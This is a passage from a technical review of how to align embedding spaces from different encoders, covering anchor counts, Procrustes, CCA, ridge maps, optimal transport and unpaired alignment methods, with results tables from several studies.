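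In *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025) measure the distance from an item to an anchor by decoding points along the straight line between them in the embedding space and adding up how much the output changes from each point to the next. This sum approximates the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path along the surface that the data occupy. On 100 images, with only eight steps along each line, the approximate distances had a rank correlation of at least 0.99 with the true geodesic distances. Stretching or bending the embedding space has little effect on the sum if the decoder compensates.

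On pairs of autoencoders trained from different random starts, this method matched images almost perfectly with few anchors, while cosine similarity needed more anchors and its results varied more with which ones were chosen. Five anchors were enough to stitch an encoder to another run's decoder. The test favoured the method because both decoders output pixels, where the two models already agree. For encoders without a decoder, Yu and colleagues had to train a classification head first, so the distances depend on that head as well as on the encoder.

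## How many anchors each method needs

The alignments described so far used between five and 1.6 million anchors. Some of that range comes from the number of dimensions, because anchors give no information about directions orthogonal to all of them, and the methods treat those directions differently. The rest depends on how strongly the two spaces are related, since a weaker relation takes more anchors to distinguish from chance.

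### Fewer anchors than dimensions

Suppose one space is an exact rotation or reflection of the other. A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, which is 73,536 for d = 384. *Random Dot Product Graphs as Dynamical Systems* (Dalla Riva, 2026) derives the same formula for networks whose links depend only on dot products between points. Although 192 anchors have more than 73,536 coordinates in total, they are too few because some of that information is redundant. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the second anchor's length and its angle to the first are the same in both spaces and add nothing. The first anchor fixes d − 1 parameters, the second d − 2, and so on, so it takes d − 1 anchors to fix all d(d − 1)/2. One more anchor is needed to choose between the two remaining candidates, a rotation and a reflection. Centring requires another, because n centred anchors span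 at most n − 1 dimensions. Two 384-dimensional spaces therefore need 385 anchors.

With fewer anchors than dimensions, Procrustes determines the map only within the anchors' span, the set of all weighted sums of their vectors. Outside the span, any rotation fits equally well. The cross-covariance has singular values of zero there, so software fills in the singular vectors arbitrarily. The formula Q = UVᵀ then gives these arbitrary directions the same weight as the ones the anchors determined.

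When there are fewer anchors than dimensions, Procrustes leaves part of the rotation undetermined, which adds a moderate amount of noise to similarity scores. For example, suppose the embeddings are unit vectors with 384 dimensions, there are 100 anchors, and half of each vector's squared length lies outside the anchors' span. The part inside the span can contribute up to 0.5 to the score of a true match. The part outside contributes a random number with a standard deviation of about 0.03, which is 0.5 divided by the square root of the 284 undetermined dimensions. This noise can still reorder candidates when a search compares thousands of them. Roschmann and colleagues use a version of Procrustes that can avoid it by projecting both spaces onto the leading singular directions and ignoring the others.

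Relative representations automatically leave out the undetermined directions. An item's dot product with an anchor depends only on the part of the item inside the anchors' span, so two items that differ only outside that span get the same list of dot products. Cosine similarity also divides every entry in the list by the item's full length, but this factor cancels when a search compares lists by their cosine. A list of 100 similarities therefore keeps at most 100 of the 384 dimensions.

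Relative representations give extra weight to the directions along which the anchors vary most. This should help with few anchors, when the other directions are poorly determined, and hurt with many. They should therefore outperform Procrustes at first but fall behind as anchors are added.

Plain CCA fails in a more misleading way because, as shown earlier, 100 anchors in two 384-dimensional spaces make every canonical correlation perfect, even if the spaces are unrelated. The correlations therefore don't show which directions will carry over to new items.

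### What a ridge penalty and PCA change

Ridge regression gives a definite answer for any number of anchors. One can rewrite its solution as

W = Y(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

For a new item x, the last factor produces Xᵀx, the list of its dot products with the anchors. The middle factor turns this list into one weight per anchor, and the prediction is the weighted sum of the anchors' partners. So a ridge map starts from the relative representation and corrects it for the anchors' similarities to each other. Like relative representations, it discards any part of x outside the anchors' span.

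The penalty also makes directions with little variance count for less. Let s be the sum of the anchors' squared coordinates along one principal direction. For each coordinate it predicts, ridge regression effectively uses s/(s + λ) of a parameter on that direction. In the running example, s is 8 in one direction and 2 in the other, so with λ = 2 the total is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 parameters instead of 2. If most directions of a 1,000-dimensional space have little variance, the total may be closer to 50, and a few hundred anchors can be enough. But the penalty shrinks low-variance directions whether they are noise or shared by both spaces.

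Applying PCA to each space first makes the number of anchors needed depend on the number of components kept instead of the full dimension. PCA itself needs no anchors, because it computes each space's components from that space's items alone. With 64 components per space, Procrustes needs 65 anchors to fix its map and CCA needs 129 to avoid guaranteed perfect correlations. After PCA, neither method can find shared directions outside the leading components.

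### When a shared direction becomes detectable

Even with these minimum counts, a real shared direction may not stand out from chance correlations. Random-matrix theory, the study of large matrices with random entries, gives a threshold for when it does, and Sun and colleagues tested that threshold on real encoders.

Keep d principal components of each space, take n pairs, and write c for d/n, which must be below one half. If the spaces are unrelated, the squared correlations that CCA finds spread over a range with an upper end of 4c(1 − c). With 64 components and 320 pairs, c is 0.2 and the upper end is 0.64, so unrelated spaces can show correlations of up to 0.8. Now add one real shared direction with a true squared correlation of r. Its sample value rises above the chance range only if r > c/(1 − c). Solving for n gives

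n > n* = d(1 + 1/r).

The table gives n* for three numbers of components. The last row corresponds to using a small text encoder without PCA.

| Components kept | Correlation 0.9 (r = 0.81) | Correlation 0.5 (r = 0.25) | Correlation 0.3 (r = 0.09) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 36 | 80 | 194 |
| 64 | 143 | 320 | 775 |
| 384 | 858 | 1,920 | 4,651 |

Even a correlation of 1 requires more than 2d pairs, which agrees with the count of 129 for 64 components. For weak correlations the 1/r term dominates, so halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of pairs required.

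Above the threshold, the squared sample correlation settles near r(1 − c + c/r)². With 64 components, a true correlation of 0.5 (r = 0.25) and 640 pairs (c = 0.1), twice the threshold, this gives 0.42, or a correlation of 0.65. CCA can detect the direction because chance alone reaches only 0.60, but it still overstates the true correlation.

CCA's estimate of the direction is also rough at this point. In this example, Bykhovskaya and Gorin's error formula puts the estimated scores about 55 degrees from the true ones at 400 pairs, 36 degrees at 640 and 21 degrees at 1,600. Retrieval needs accurate directions, so n* is a minimum for CCA, and a comfortable number of pairs is several times larger.

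### Does the threshold hold for real encoders?

These formulas are proven for normally distributed data, and the threshold has been extended to some other distributions. Real embeddings don't exactly meet the assumptions of either result. In every set of image, scan or audio embeddings that Sun and colleagues examined, at least three quarters of the 64 leading components had tails too heavy or too light for a normal distribution.

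They tested the formulas on CT-RATE, a collection of chest CT scans with radiologists' reports. They combined 15 scan encoders with five sizes of the language model Qwen3.5 and two of its layers, and varied the number of components from 16 to 128 and the number of pairs from 100 to 1,600. In each of the resulting 2,550 settings, they compared the three largest squared correlations with the predicted values, and the median error was 0.016. Normally distributed data of the same size gave a median error of 0.006, so the departure from theory is real but small. The formulas predicted the number of detectable directions to within one in 71% of the settings. On four other collections, the median error ranged from 0.008 for photographs with captions to 0.030 for chest X-rays with reports.

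Sun and colleagues found nine shared directions between their final pair of encoders, VoxelFM for the scans and Qwen3.5-9B for the reports. They predicted that detecting these directions would take between 145 and 1,032 pairs, with the upper figure corresponding to a correlation of only about 0.26.

Alignment became useful well before that. Sun and colleagues fitted a ridge map from scans to reports and used it to predict 18 medical findings, measuring the result by AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen scan with a finding scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average AUROC was 0.69 with 50 pairs, 0.73 with 100 and 0.81 with 1,600. By the formula, none of the nine directions was detectable with 50 or 100 pairs.

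The formula assumes that CCA treats all 64 components alike, while a ridge map favours those with the most variance. If the strongest shared direction lies within the first 16 components, a method restricted to these would need only about 36 pairs to detect it. The threshold is therefore specific to the method and the number of components, and a method that makes better use of variance can succeed with fewer pairs.

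### A pilot with 200 pairs

Sun and colleagues also used the formulas to choose an encoder before collecting a full set of pairs.

1. Reduce each space to 64 principal components, and compute the squared canonical correlations on 200 pairs.
2. Keep the correlations that exceed both the upper end of the chance range and 95% of the largest values found after shuffling the pairs, over 100 shuffles.
3. Invert the formula for the sample correlation to estimate the true r of each direction kept, and compute its n*.
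4. Add up the estimated values of r, and choose the encoder with the highest total.

They ran five such pilots on the 15 scan encoders and compared each ranking with the encoders' actual AUROC at 1,600 pairs. The median rank correlation was 0.81. In four pilots the top-ranked encoder was a version of VoxelFM, within 0.0011 of the best AUROC, and in the fifth it was an encoder that was 0.010 worse. Ranking only the scan encoders made sense because the choice of scan encoder accounted for 99% of the variance in AUROC on this task, and the choice of text model for less than 1%, when the classifier was trained on report text.

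A simpler score would have worked as well as the total. Sun and colleagues repeated the pilot 50 times and compared the total with other scores computed from the same pairs. The shortfall in the table is the average AUROC gap between the chosen encoder and the best one.

| Score | Rank correlation, 200 pairs | Shortfall, 200 pairs | Rank correlation, 400 pairs | Shortfall, 400 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
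| Total of estimated r | 0.70 | 0.0039 | 0.82 | 0.0007 |
| Largest squared sample correlation | 0.72 | 0.0025 | 0.91 | 0.0003 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.75 | 0.0039 | 0.76 | 0.0013 |
| Centred kernel alignment | 0.79 | 0.0087 | 0.81 | 0.0096 |

Ranking the encoders by the largest sample correlation was slightly more accurate than ranking them by the total, and it led to better choices. Centred kernel alignment had the highest rank correlation at 200 pairs, but the encoder it ranked first was never the best one.

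The pilot's main advantage is that it also predicts how many pairs each direction needs, but only for directions it can already detect. With 64 components and 200 pairs, c/(1 − c) is 0.47, so a direction needs a true correlation of about 0.69 to stand out. For weaker directions, the pilot shows only that 200 pairs are too few. Sun and colleagues needed about 2,000 patients to estimate the range of 145 to 1,032.

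### Fifteen to 500 anchors

Text models can be aligned with very few anchors, but the alignment is poor. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, studied two overlapping document collections, each embedded by a different text model. The task is to find the documents that appear in both, using only the vectors and a few known matches, which serve as anchors. They fitted several maps on the same anchors, then proposed a match wherever two vectors were each other's nearest neighbours after correcting for vectors that lie close to many others.

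The table shows results for a collection of scientific abstracts, embedded by a Mistral and an OpenAI model. Fewer than half of the documents in each model's set had a match in the other. Recall is the share of true matches a method found, and precision, in brackets, is the share of its proposed matches that were correct.

| Method | 15 anchors | 20 anchors | 30 anchors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
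| Least-squares linear map | 5.2% (2.9%) | 11.5% (6.1%) | 23.6% (10.9%) |
| CCA | 4.9% (26.3%) | 10.0% (33.4%) | 26.4% (53.7%) |
| Procrustes | 5.3% (29.3%) | 10.5% (41.6%) | 29.6% (62.3%) |
| Small neural network | 1.3% (21.7%) | 3.8% (29.0%) | 11.8% (40.3%) |

The three linear methods found similar numbers of matches, but the unconstrained map proposed far more wrong ones. The neural network, the most flexible method, found the fewest matches at every budget. Doubling the number of anchors from 15 to 30 raised the recall of Procrustes more than fivefold. With 15 anchors, Procrustes also had slightly higher recall than CCA in five other combinations of models and collections, but its recall there ranged from 1% to 12%. On a collection of 5.4 million documents, it found less than 1% of the matches with 30 anchors. The paper's own method, which turns its most reliable matches into new anchors,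 found 88% of the matches among the abstracts with the same 15 anchors.

*On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations* (Sarkar, 2026) compared methods for aligning image and text embeddings on 1,000 photographs from Flickr30k. The image encoder was DINOv2 and the text encoder was MiniLM, a small model. Each photograph's text was represented by the average of its five caption embeddings. The table gives Recall@1 from image to text. The functional map, which Sarkar proposed, builds a graph of nearest neighbours in each space and maps between the graphs' broadest patterns of variation.

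| Method | 20 anchors | 100 anchors | 500 anchors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procrustes | 2.1% | 12.1% | 55.5% |
| Relative representations | 3.4% | 13.4% | 26.6% |
| CCA | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Functional map | 0.9% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Anchors as a share of the 1,000 test pairs | 2% | 10% | 50% |

The table appears to match the prediction that relative representations do better with few anchors and Procrustes does better with more. A Recall@1 of 55.5% from 500 pairs would also be remarkable, since CLIP scored 79.5% on the same photographs after training on 400 million pairs.

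However, the last row suggests another explanation, that the test included the anchors. Sarkar seems to have drawn them from the same 1,000 pairs used for the test, and the paper does not mention removing them or name a code release that would settle the matter. At every budget, the recall of Procrustes is almost the same as the anchors' share of the test. This also holds from text to image, where recall is 2.0%, 10.8% and 54.4%.

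Procrustes would easily match the anchors it was fitted on, even if the two spaces were unrelated. If both sets of vectors were pure noise, spread evenly over 384 dimensions, the best rotation for 500 pairs would still give matching vectors an average cosine similarity of nearly 0.7, while wrong pairs would mostly stay within 0.1 of zero. If Procrustes found the right text for every anchor, it also found the right text for 1 of the 980 other photographs with 20 anchors, 21 of 900 with 100, and 55 of 500 with 500. Its Recall@1 on new items would then be about 0.1%, 2% and 11%. The last figure is close to the 12% that Balestriero and LeCun got from their weakest text encoder with about 1,000 pairs, also choosing among 1,000 captions.

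The figures for relative representations probably include some of the same benefit. An anchor's list has a 1 at its own position in both spaces, but that is only one entry in 500, so many anchors may still miss their partners. The comparison between the two methods at 500 anchors is therefore unreliable, and so is the point at which one overtakes the other. Sarkar also reports only one random seed, and cut DINOv2's vectors from 768 coordinates to 384 to match the text encoder, without regard to which coordinates were important.

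Sarkar attributes the failure of CCA to having too few anchors for 384 dimensions, which would explain failure on new items. But if the test included the anchors, CCA should have found most of them, because with 500 anchors it fits them perfectly along at least 269 directions. A score of zero would then suggest a numerical failure, perhaps from trying to invert a covariance matrix that has no inverse.

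CCA with a ridge penalty can work with fewer anchors than dimensions. Roschmann and colleagues fitted it on 1,000 pairs of speech recordings and transcripts, using a text encoder with 4,096 dimensions. Among about 2,600 test pairs, it reached a Recall@1 of 72% from speech to text and 75% in the other direction. A linear map trained by contrastive learning, which pulls matching items together and pushes others apart, reached 56% and 66% on the same pairs. Speech and its transcript share much more information than a photograph and its caption, so these results are weak evidence about images.

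Sarkar also found that the graphs behind the functional map had nearly the same spectra for DINOv2 and MiniLM, meaning that variation was spread similarly from coarse to fine scales. The individual patterns of variation, however, did not correspond between the two spaces.

### Hundreds to thousands of pairs

The choice of method made a large difference on CT scans, where the directions shared with the reports hold only a small part of the variance. Sun and colleagues fitted each method on the same pairs and embeddings, then used it to predict 18 findings in 3,002 new scans. They scored each finding in two ways. The first compares the mapped scan with the embeddings of two short sentences, one stating that the finding is present and the other that it is absent. The second applies a classifier trained on the embeddings of labelled reports, with no labelled scans. Each cell in the table gives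 the AUROC from the sentences, then the AUROC from the classifier.

| Method | 100 pairs | 400 pairs | 1,600 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procrustes | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| CCA | 0.64 / 0.55 | 0.66 / 0.61 | 0.66 / 0.68 |
| Stored anchors, ASIF style | 0.66 / 0.60 | 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.70 / 0.67 |
| CCA, then an affine map to the reports | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.79 |
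| Ridge regression | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.73 / 0.81 |

Ridge regression was best at every number of pairs and under both scoring methods. CCA with the classifier was close to chance at 100 pairs and improved the most with more pairs, as expected, because spurious correlations dominate it when there are few pairs. The method in the fourth row, by Hadgi and colleagues, combines both remedies described above. It keeps only 50 canonical directions, applies a ridge penalty and then predicts the reports' embeddings.

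Ridge regression does better partly because of the task. The classifier needs vectors that resemble report embeddings, which a least-squares map is built to predict. Procrustes preserves all the variation among the scans at full size, including variation that no report describes. Sun and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Kamai and colleagues that draws a similar distinction between CCA, which whitens both spaces and fails when irrelevant variation happens to be correlated between them, and regression, which whitens only the space it starts from. A retrieval test might rank the methods differently.

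The AUROC also overstates how well the maps capture particular findings, because a score that only ranks patients by how ill they are overall would do fairly well. In a test on other patients, with a smaller text model, Sun and colleagues compared only patients with similar numbers of findings and reports of similar length. The sentence scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.54 for ridge regression, Procrustes, CCA and stored anchors at 1,600 pairs. With the classifier, ridge regression scored 0.70, Procrustes 0.67, CCA 0.64 and stored anchors 0.63, so ridge regression's lead over Procrustes was much smaller than in the table.

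Sun and colleagues had too few pairs for more flexible maps. When they used contrastive learning to train a small neural network for each encoder on the same pairs, the networks scored 0.08 to 0.10 below ridge regression with the report classifier at 100, 400 and 1,600 pairs. A classifier trained directly on the paired scans, with labels taken from their reports, scored 0.70, 0.77 and 0.81. Alignment was therefore clearly worthwhile at 100 pairs but barely at 1,600.

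With 10,000 pairs, the linear methods perform similarly. Roschmann and colleagues fitted them on captioned photographs from the web, using the image encoder DINOv3 and the text encoder NV-Embed-v2, and tested them on COCO, another set of captioned photographs. Recall@1, averaged over both directions, was 21.1% for Procrustes, 21.5% for CCA with a ridge penalty and 24.2% for a linear map trained by contrastive learning. Contrastive training optimizes the ranking directly, which seems to help when there are enough pairs. The same kind of map failed with 100 pairs and did worse than CCA on the 1,000 speech recordings.

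The contrastive map reached 40.5% with a million web pairs and 36.6% with 10,000 pairs from COCO itself, so anchors that resembled the test items worked nearly as well as a hundred times as many web pairs. On ImageNet, however, the map fitted on the COCO pairs classified only 22% of photographs correctly, compared with 36% for the map fitted on 10,000 web pairs, probably because COCO's captions mention far fewer kinds of object.

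## Aligning with a handful of anchors or none

The maps in the previous section used only anchors, but unpaired items are much easier to collect. A researcher with 100 captioned photographs can usually find a million other photographs and a million unrelated captions. Their embeddings show the shape of each space, though not which caption belongs to which photograph. If the shapes are similar enough, an algorithm can line them up roughly, guess which items match, and fit an ordinary map to the guessed pairs.

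The simplest way to guess a point's match is to take its nearest neighbour. This works badly in high dimensions, where a few vectors, called hubs, are the nearest neighbours of many others. Optimal transport matches all the points together, maximising total similarity while requiring each point to send or receive a fixed amount of mass, so a hub cannot be matched to every query. Kordes and Dorent compared the two rules on 400 captioned photographs, using similarities to anchors as the scores. The true partner was among the top ten candidates for 80% of queries with optimal transport, and for 64% to 67% with nearest neighbours.

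### Growing 15 anchors into 300

In *Bootstrapping Parallel Anchors for Relative Representations* (2023), Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues used optimal transport to find new anchors. They shuffled the FastText and Word2Vec vectors of about 20,000 shared words and kept only 15 known pairs as seeds. They picked another 285 anchors at random in one space and searched for their partners in the other.

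1. Give each missing partner a random vector.
2. Describe every word in each space by its similarities to that space's 300 anchors.
3. Match the two sets of lists by optimal transport.
4. Adjust the missing partners so that matched lists agree more closely, and return to step 2.
5. After 250 rounds, replace each adjusted vector with the nearest real word vector.

With the 15 seeds alone, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.11 in one direction and 0.15 in the other. The grown anchors raised it to 0.99 in both, slightly above the 0.94 and 0.98 reached with 300 true anchors. They could do better than the true anchors because the procedure searches for partners that make the lists agree, and a word's real counterpart is not always the best choice for that.

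The word test was favourable because every word had an exact counterpart in the other space, which is not true of product reviews in English and Spanish. A classifier trained on English reviews and applied to Spanish ones had an F1 score of 0.44 with the seeds, 0.48 with grown anchors and 0.51 with 300 true anchors. Growing the anchors therefore closed a little over half of the gap between the seeds and the true anchors, and the result in the other direction was similar.

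### Unpaired items as training data

SOTAlign (Roschmann et al.) starts from thousands of pairs and adds a million unpaired items of each kind. It fits a CCA or Procrustes map on the pairs, then uses that map as a teacher for two small trainable layers, one on top of each encoder. The encoders stay frozen, but the final alignment can't be computed in one step.

In each round of training, the teacher scores a batch of photographs against a batch of captions, and optimal transport turns the scores into a plan of likely matches. The trainable layers produce their own scores and plan, and the loss penalizes the difference between the two plans. A separate loss term pulls known pairs together.

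Comparing plans instead of scores helps because a teacher fitted on few pairs gets many details wrong. A CCA teacher fitted on 10,000 web pairs had an average Recall@1 of 21.5% on COCO. Training the layers to reproduce its scores raised this only to 23.5%, while training them to reproduce its plan raised it to 30.3%. Layers trained on the plan can change any score that does not alter the matching.

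Layers trained on the 10,000 pairs alone reached about 25% at best, so the unpaired items added about five points. Overall, SOTAlign matched training on pairs alone with roughly a quarter as many pairs. With 1,000 speech recordings and their transcripts, plus 100,000 unpaired items of each kind, SOTAlign reached a Recall@1 of 78% from speech to text and 83% from text to speech, compared with 72% and 75% for CCA on the same pairs.

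SOTAlign failed on COCO when it had only 100 web pairs, as did training on the pairs alone. A teacher fitted on so few pairs offers little to refine with unpaired data. Poor unpaired data did much less harm than having too few pairs. When Roschmann and colleagues replaced the unpaired embeddings with random vectors, the results stayed close to those of training on pairs alone.

Kordes and Dorent designed their October 2026 method for 100 to 500 pairs. They also train a small layer on top of each frozen encoder, but they replace the linear teacher with relative representations. They correct these representations for directions that the anchors over-represent. They then solve one optimal transport problem over the whole unpaired collection and train the layers to reproduce the resulting plan. This distillation lets the system handle new items without storing the anchors.

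The table gives Recall@1 among 400 candidates with 500 pairs, averaged over both directions. The last column is for matching molecules to written descriptions. The unpaired photographs and captions came from different halves of the collection, so no photograph's own caption was among the unpaired captions.

| Method | Flickr30k | COCO | Molecules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSA, pairs only | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
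| Stored anchors (ASIF), pairs only | 10.0% | 14.7% | 11.5% |
| Small layers, pairs only | 22.2% | 14.8% | 15.6% |
| SOTAlign | 35.4% | 30.7% | 20.3% |
| Kordes and Dorent | 36.3% | 29.7% | 22.1% |

The two methods that use unpaired items perform about equally well on photographs and clearly beat the others. SOTAlign works here with far fewer pairs than in its own main tests, probably because the pairs, unpaired items and test items all come from one collection and there are only 400 candidates. In a small timing test, the new method trained in 5 seconds and SOTAlign in 75.

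On Flickr30k, the share of queries with the right answer among the top ten kept rising with more unpaired items, from about 63% with 100 to 80% with 30,000. By about 8,000 pairs, however, layers trained on the pairs alone had caught up.

### What unpaired data cannot settle

Zero-pair alignment uses no known matches, so it can rely only on the shapes of the two point clouds. If a cloud is symmetric, it fits the other in more than one way, and more unpaired data doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

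Without labels, the positions of the four anchors in spaces A and B aren't enough to determine the correct map. The anchors form a rhombus in each space, with corners at distances 2, 1, 2 and 1 from the centre. Four rotations or reflections send A's rhombus exactly onto B's: the correct quarter turn, the quarter turn in the opposite direction, and two reflections. Adding the test item, at (2, 1) in A and (−1, 2) in B, identifies the correct map, because only the correct quarter turn sends the first point to the second.

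Real embedding spaces could have far more such symmetries. Flipping any principal axis of a normally distributed cloud leaves it unchanged, so with 64 axes there would be 2⁶⁴ equally good maps. If the cloud were also whitened, every rotation would fit. Zero-pair methods therefore depend on irregular features such as clusters at unequal distances from one another, as when pictures of cats lie closer to pictures of dogs than to pictures of aeroplanes. Dar (2025) conjectures in *mini-vec2vec* that the similarities between clusters are usually enough to identify a unique matching, but this is not guaranteed. A few known pairs can resolve symmetries that remain even with a million unpaired items.

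### Wasserstein Procrustes

Zero-pair alignment began with word vectors. In *Word Translation without Parallel Data* (2018), Alexis Conneau and colleagues introduced a method known as MUSE. They trained a linear map against a discriminator network that learned to distinguish mapped word vectors of one language from real word vectors of the other. When the discriminator could no longer distinguish them, the two sets of vectors overlapped. Kordes and Dorent note that zero-pair methods are known to succeed between languages, though Yin and colleagues add that they can fail even when a good linear map exists.

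Wasserstein Procrustes uses no second network. It looks for the rotation and one-to-one matching that together bring the two point clouds closest, updating one and then the other in alternating steps.

1. Keep the rotation fixed, and find the matching with the highest total score.
2. Treat those matches as anchors, and compute the orthogonal Procrustes map.

Each step has an exact solution, and neither can make the total worse, but alternating them can stop at the wrong answer. For the five items of A and B, without centring, the dot products of matched vectors add up to 15 under the correct quarter turn. If the procedure starts from the quarter turn in the opposite direction, it converges to a rotation with a total of only 11.7, and all five matches are wrong. Neither step can improve on this result, because the matching is the best one for that rotation and the rotation is the best one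 for that matching.

The starting point therefore decides whether the method works, and recent versions start from clusters instead of individual items.

### Text models

Rishi Jha and colleagues extended the adversarial approach to whole sentences in 2025 with vec2vec. An attacker who steals a database of embeddings from an unknown model could use it to translate them into a known model's space, then apply existing tools that recover text from embeddings.

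Mini-vec2vec, Dar's successor to vec2vec, learns a single linear map without adversarial training. It groups each space into 20 clusters and computes a table of similarities between the cluster centres in each space. It then solves a quadratic assignment problem to find the ordering of one set of centres that makes the two tables agree best. The matched centres serve as anchors for relative representations. Because a single clustering is unreliable, Dar repeats the procedure 30 times and combines the matched centres from all the runs. The method then pairs each sentence with the average of its 50 nearest neighbours in the other space, since no sentence has an exact partner there. A Procrustes fit with several rounds of refinement gives the final map.

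Dar tested mini-vec2vec on 60,000 questions typed into a search engine, in all 20 directed pairings of five text encoders. The two encoders in each test saw different questions. Among 8,192 held-out questions, Recall@1 was between 96% and 100%, while the published figures for vec2vec ranged from 82% to 100%. Mini-vec2vec took under ten minutes on a CPU. Vec2vec took one to seven days on a GPU and used about two million sentences.

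The known failures of mini-vec2vec are mild. On the encoders GTR and GTE, the method often settled on a worse solution until Dar raised the number of clusters to 30, but even the failed runs found the right sentence about 90% of the time. Vec2vec is less stable. When *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* reran both methods on the same kind of questions with ten encoder pairs, vec2vec had an average FOSCTTM of 0.41, not far from chance, compared with 0.0003 for mini-vec2vec.

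### Images and text

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, made the problem smaller by matching categories. They averaged each category's image embeddings and, separately, its text description embeddings, then looked for the ordering that made the distances between categories agree between the two sets of averages. They tried 33 image models and 27 language models on four data sets.

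Even with averages, the search is hard, because N categories have N! possible orderings. Schnaus and colleagues found that a leading commercial solver failed on problems with fewer than 30 categories, so they wrote their own. Their solver recovered correct matches for some sets of categories but not others, and they developed a way to pick sets that were likely to work. The method also yields a classifier that needs no labelled images. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 37%, against 10% for chance.

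They justified the approach by showing that agreement between the two spaces falls steadily as more of the true matches are shuffled. But Schnaus and colleagues saw the same decline with untrained networks, so some of the shared structure must come from the images and texts themselves. The decline is therefore weak evidence that training makes models alike.

GeoWarP, from *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, aligns individual items. It matches cluster centres much as mini-vec2vec does but with a stronger solver, then refines the result by Wasserstein Procrustes. On COCO, with seven image models and three language models, its average FOSCTTM was 0.154, compared with 0.223 for mini-vec2vec (lower is better). At that level, the alignment captures the general subject of a photograph but rarely its details, which is enough for rough classification. With the encoders Schnaus and colleagues used,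 accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 37% to 69%.

GeoWarP does not need the photographs and captions to come from the same data set; FOSCTTM rose only to 0.236 when they did not. Both stages can also use known pairs alongside the guessed ones. On the one encoder pair tested, GeoWarP with up to 20 known pairs had an FOSCTTM at least 14 times lower than the best competing method's. The competitors, including SOTAlign, needed at least 100 known pairs to match GeoWarP with none. With 1,000 pairs, a plain orthogonal map nearly caught up with GeoWarP.

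### CCA without pairs

Ben-Ari, Talmon and Shaham (2026), in *Unpaired Canonical Correlation Analysis*, apply the same idea to CCA. They whiten both spaces, match cluster centres by solving a quadratic assignment problem, repeat this several times, and run ordinary CCA on all the matched centres.

Ben-Ari and colleagues' theory explains why this might find the right pairing. Under CCA, the best pairing has the largest sum of canonical correlations, but it is very hard to search for. They proved that the pairing with the largest sum of squared correlations solves a quadratic assignment problem, for which good approximate solvers exist. The two pairings are the same if the best one also has a higher largest correlation than every other pairing, a higher sum of its two largest, and so on.

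They checked this condition on 8,000 captioned photographs by shuffling the true pairs, and the sums fell as they shuffled more. Random shuffles are an easy test, though, because a solver searches for the highest-scoring pairing, and a well-chosen wrong pairing can score much better than a random one.

To measure the result, they trained a classifier on the shared coordinates of one space and applied it to the other. The handwritten digits come with three numerical descriptions of each image, which give three pairs of spaces.

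| Data | Without pairs | CCA with true pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, first pair of descriptions | 29% | 56% |
| Digits, second pair | 32% | 52% |
| Digits, third pair | 56% | 63% |
| Two measurements of single cells | 85% | 89% |
| COCO photographs and captions | 23% | 23% |

The method did well on cells but lost up to half the accuracy on digits. The equal scores on COCO are less impressive because CCA with true pairs also did poorly there. Yin and colleagues tested image–text matching directly and found a FOSCTTM of 0.33 for unpaired CCA. Whitening may be part of the reason, since it removes differences in variance that could help align the two clouds.

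### Using many encoders at once

Even when nobody knows which caption belongs to which photograph, every image encoder can process the same photographs, so their embeddings can be matched exactly without any labelling. The same is true of text encoders and captions. ConsensusAlign (Yin and colleagues, November 2026) uses these matches to build one combined space for images and another for text.

For images and text separately, the method concatenates the vectors from all the encoders and keeps 768 principal components. It runs Wasserstein Procrustes once, between the two combined spaces. It then connects each encoder to its combined space with an ordinary Procrustes map, fitted on the known matches. Multiplying the three maps (image encoder to combined image space, to combined text space, to text encoder) gives a single matrix for any image-text pair of encoders, so a search needs only that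 matrix and the two encoders.

Yin and colleagues compared the zero-pair methods on COCO, using seven image encoders, three text encoders and five random seeds, for a total of 105 fits. The photographs came from one half of the training set and the captions from the other, with about 41,000 items in each half. A fit counts as failed if its FOSCTTM exceeds 0.05. The last two columns give image-to-text Recall@1 on Flickr30k and accuracy on ImageNet for some of the encoders.

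| Method | FOSCTTM | Failed fits | Flickr30k | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vec2vec | 0.478 | 105 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MUSE | 0.431 | 105 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Unpaired CCA | 0.330 | 105 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| mini-vec2vec | 0.230 | 102 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| GeoWarP | 0.146 | 68 | 6.2% | 4.3% |
| ConsensusAlign | 0.010 | 0 | 22.0% | 12.1% |
| Procrustes on 41,391 true pairs | 0.004 | 0 | 36.0% | 19.3% |

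ConsensusAlign recovered well over half of what a rotation fitted on all the true pairs could achieve, in 36 minutes on one processor. For one encoder pair, it matched a rotation fitted on 200 to 500 true pairs. Combining the encoders probably helps because their individual peculiarities partly cancel out. The two combined spaces had a centred kernel alignment of 0.73, higher than any single image encoder had with any single text encoder.

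The same experiment shows two reasons why fits on single pairs of encoders fail. In 48 of GeoWarP's failed fits, the alignment was poor but better than chance. In 44 of these, ConsensusAlign's map scored higher on GeoWarP's own criterion, so the search had stopped too early, as in the five-item example. The other 17 failures with stored maps were close to chance. In 15 of them, the wrong map scored higher on that criterion than the better one, so improving the search could not fix them.

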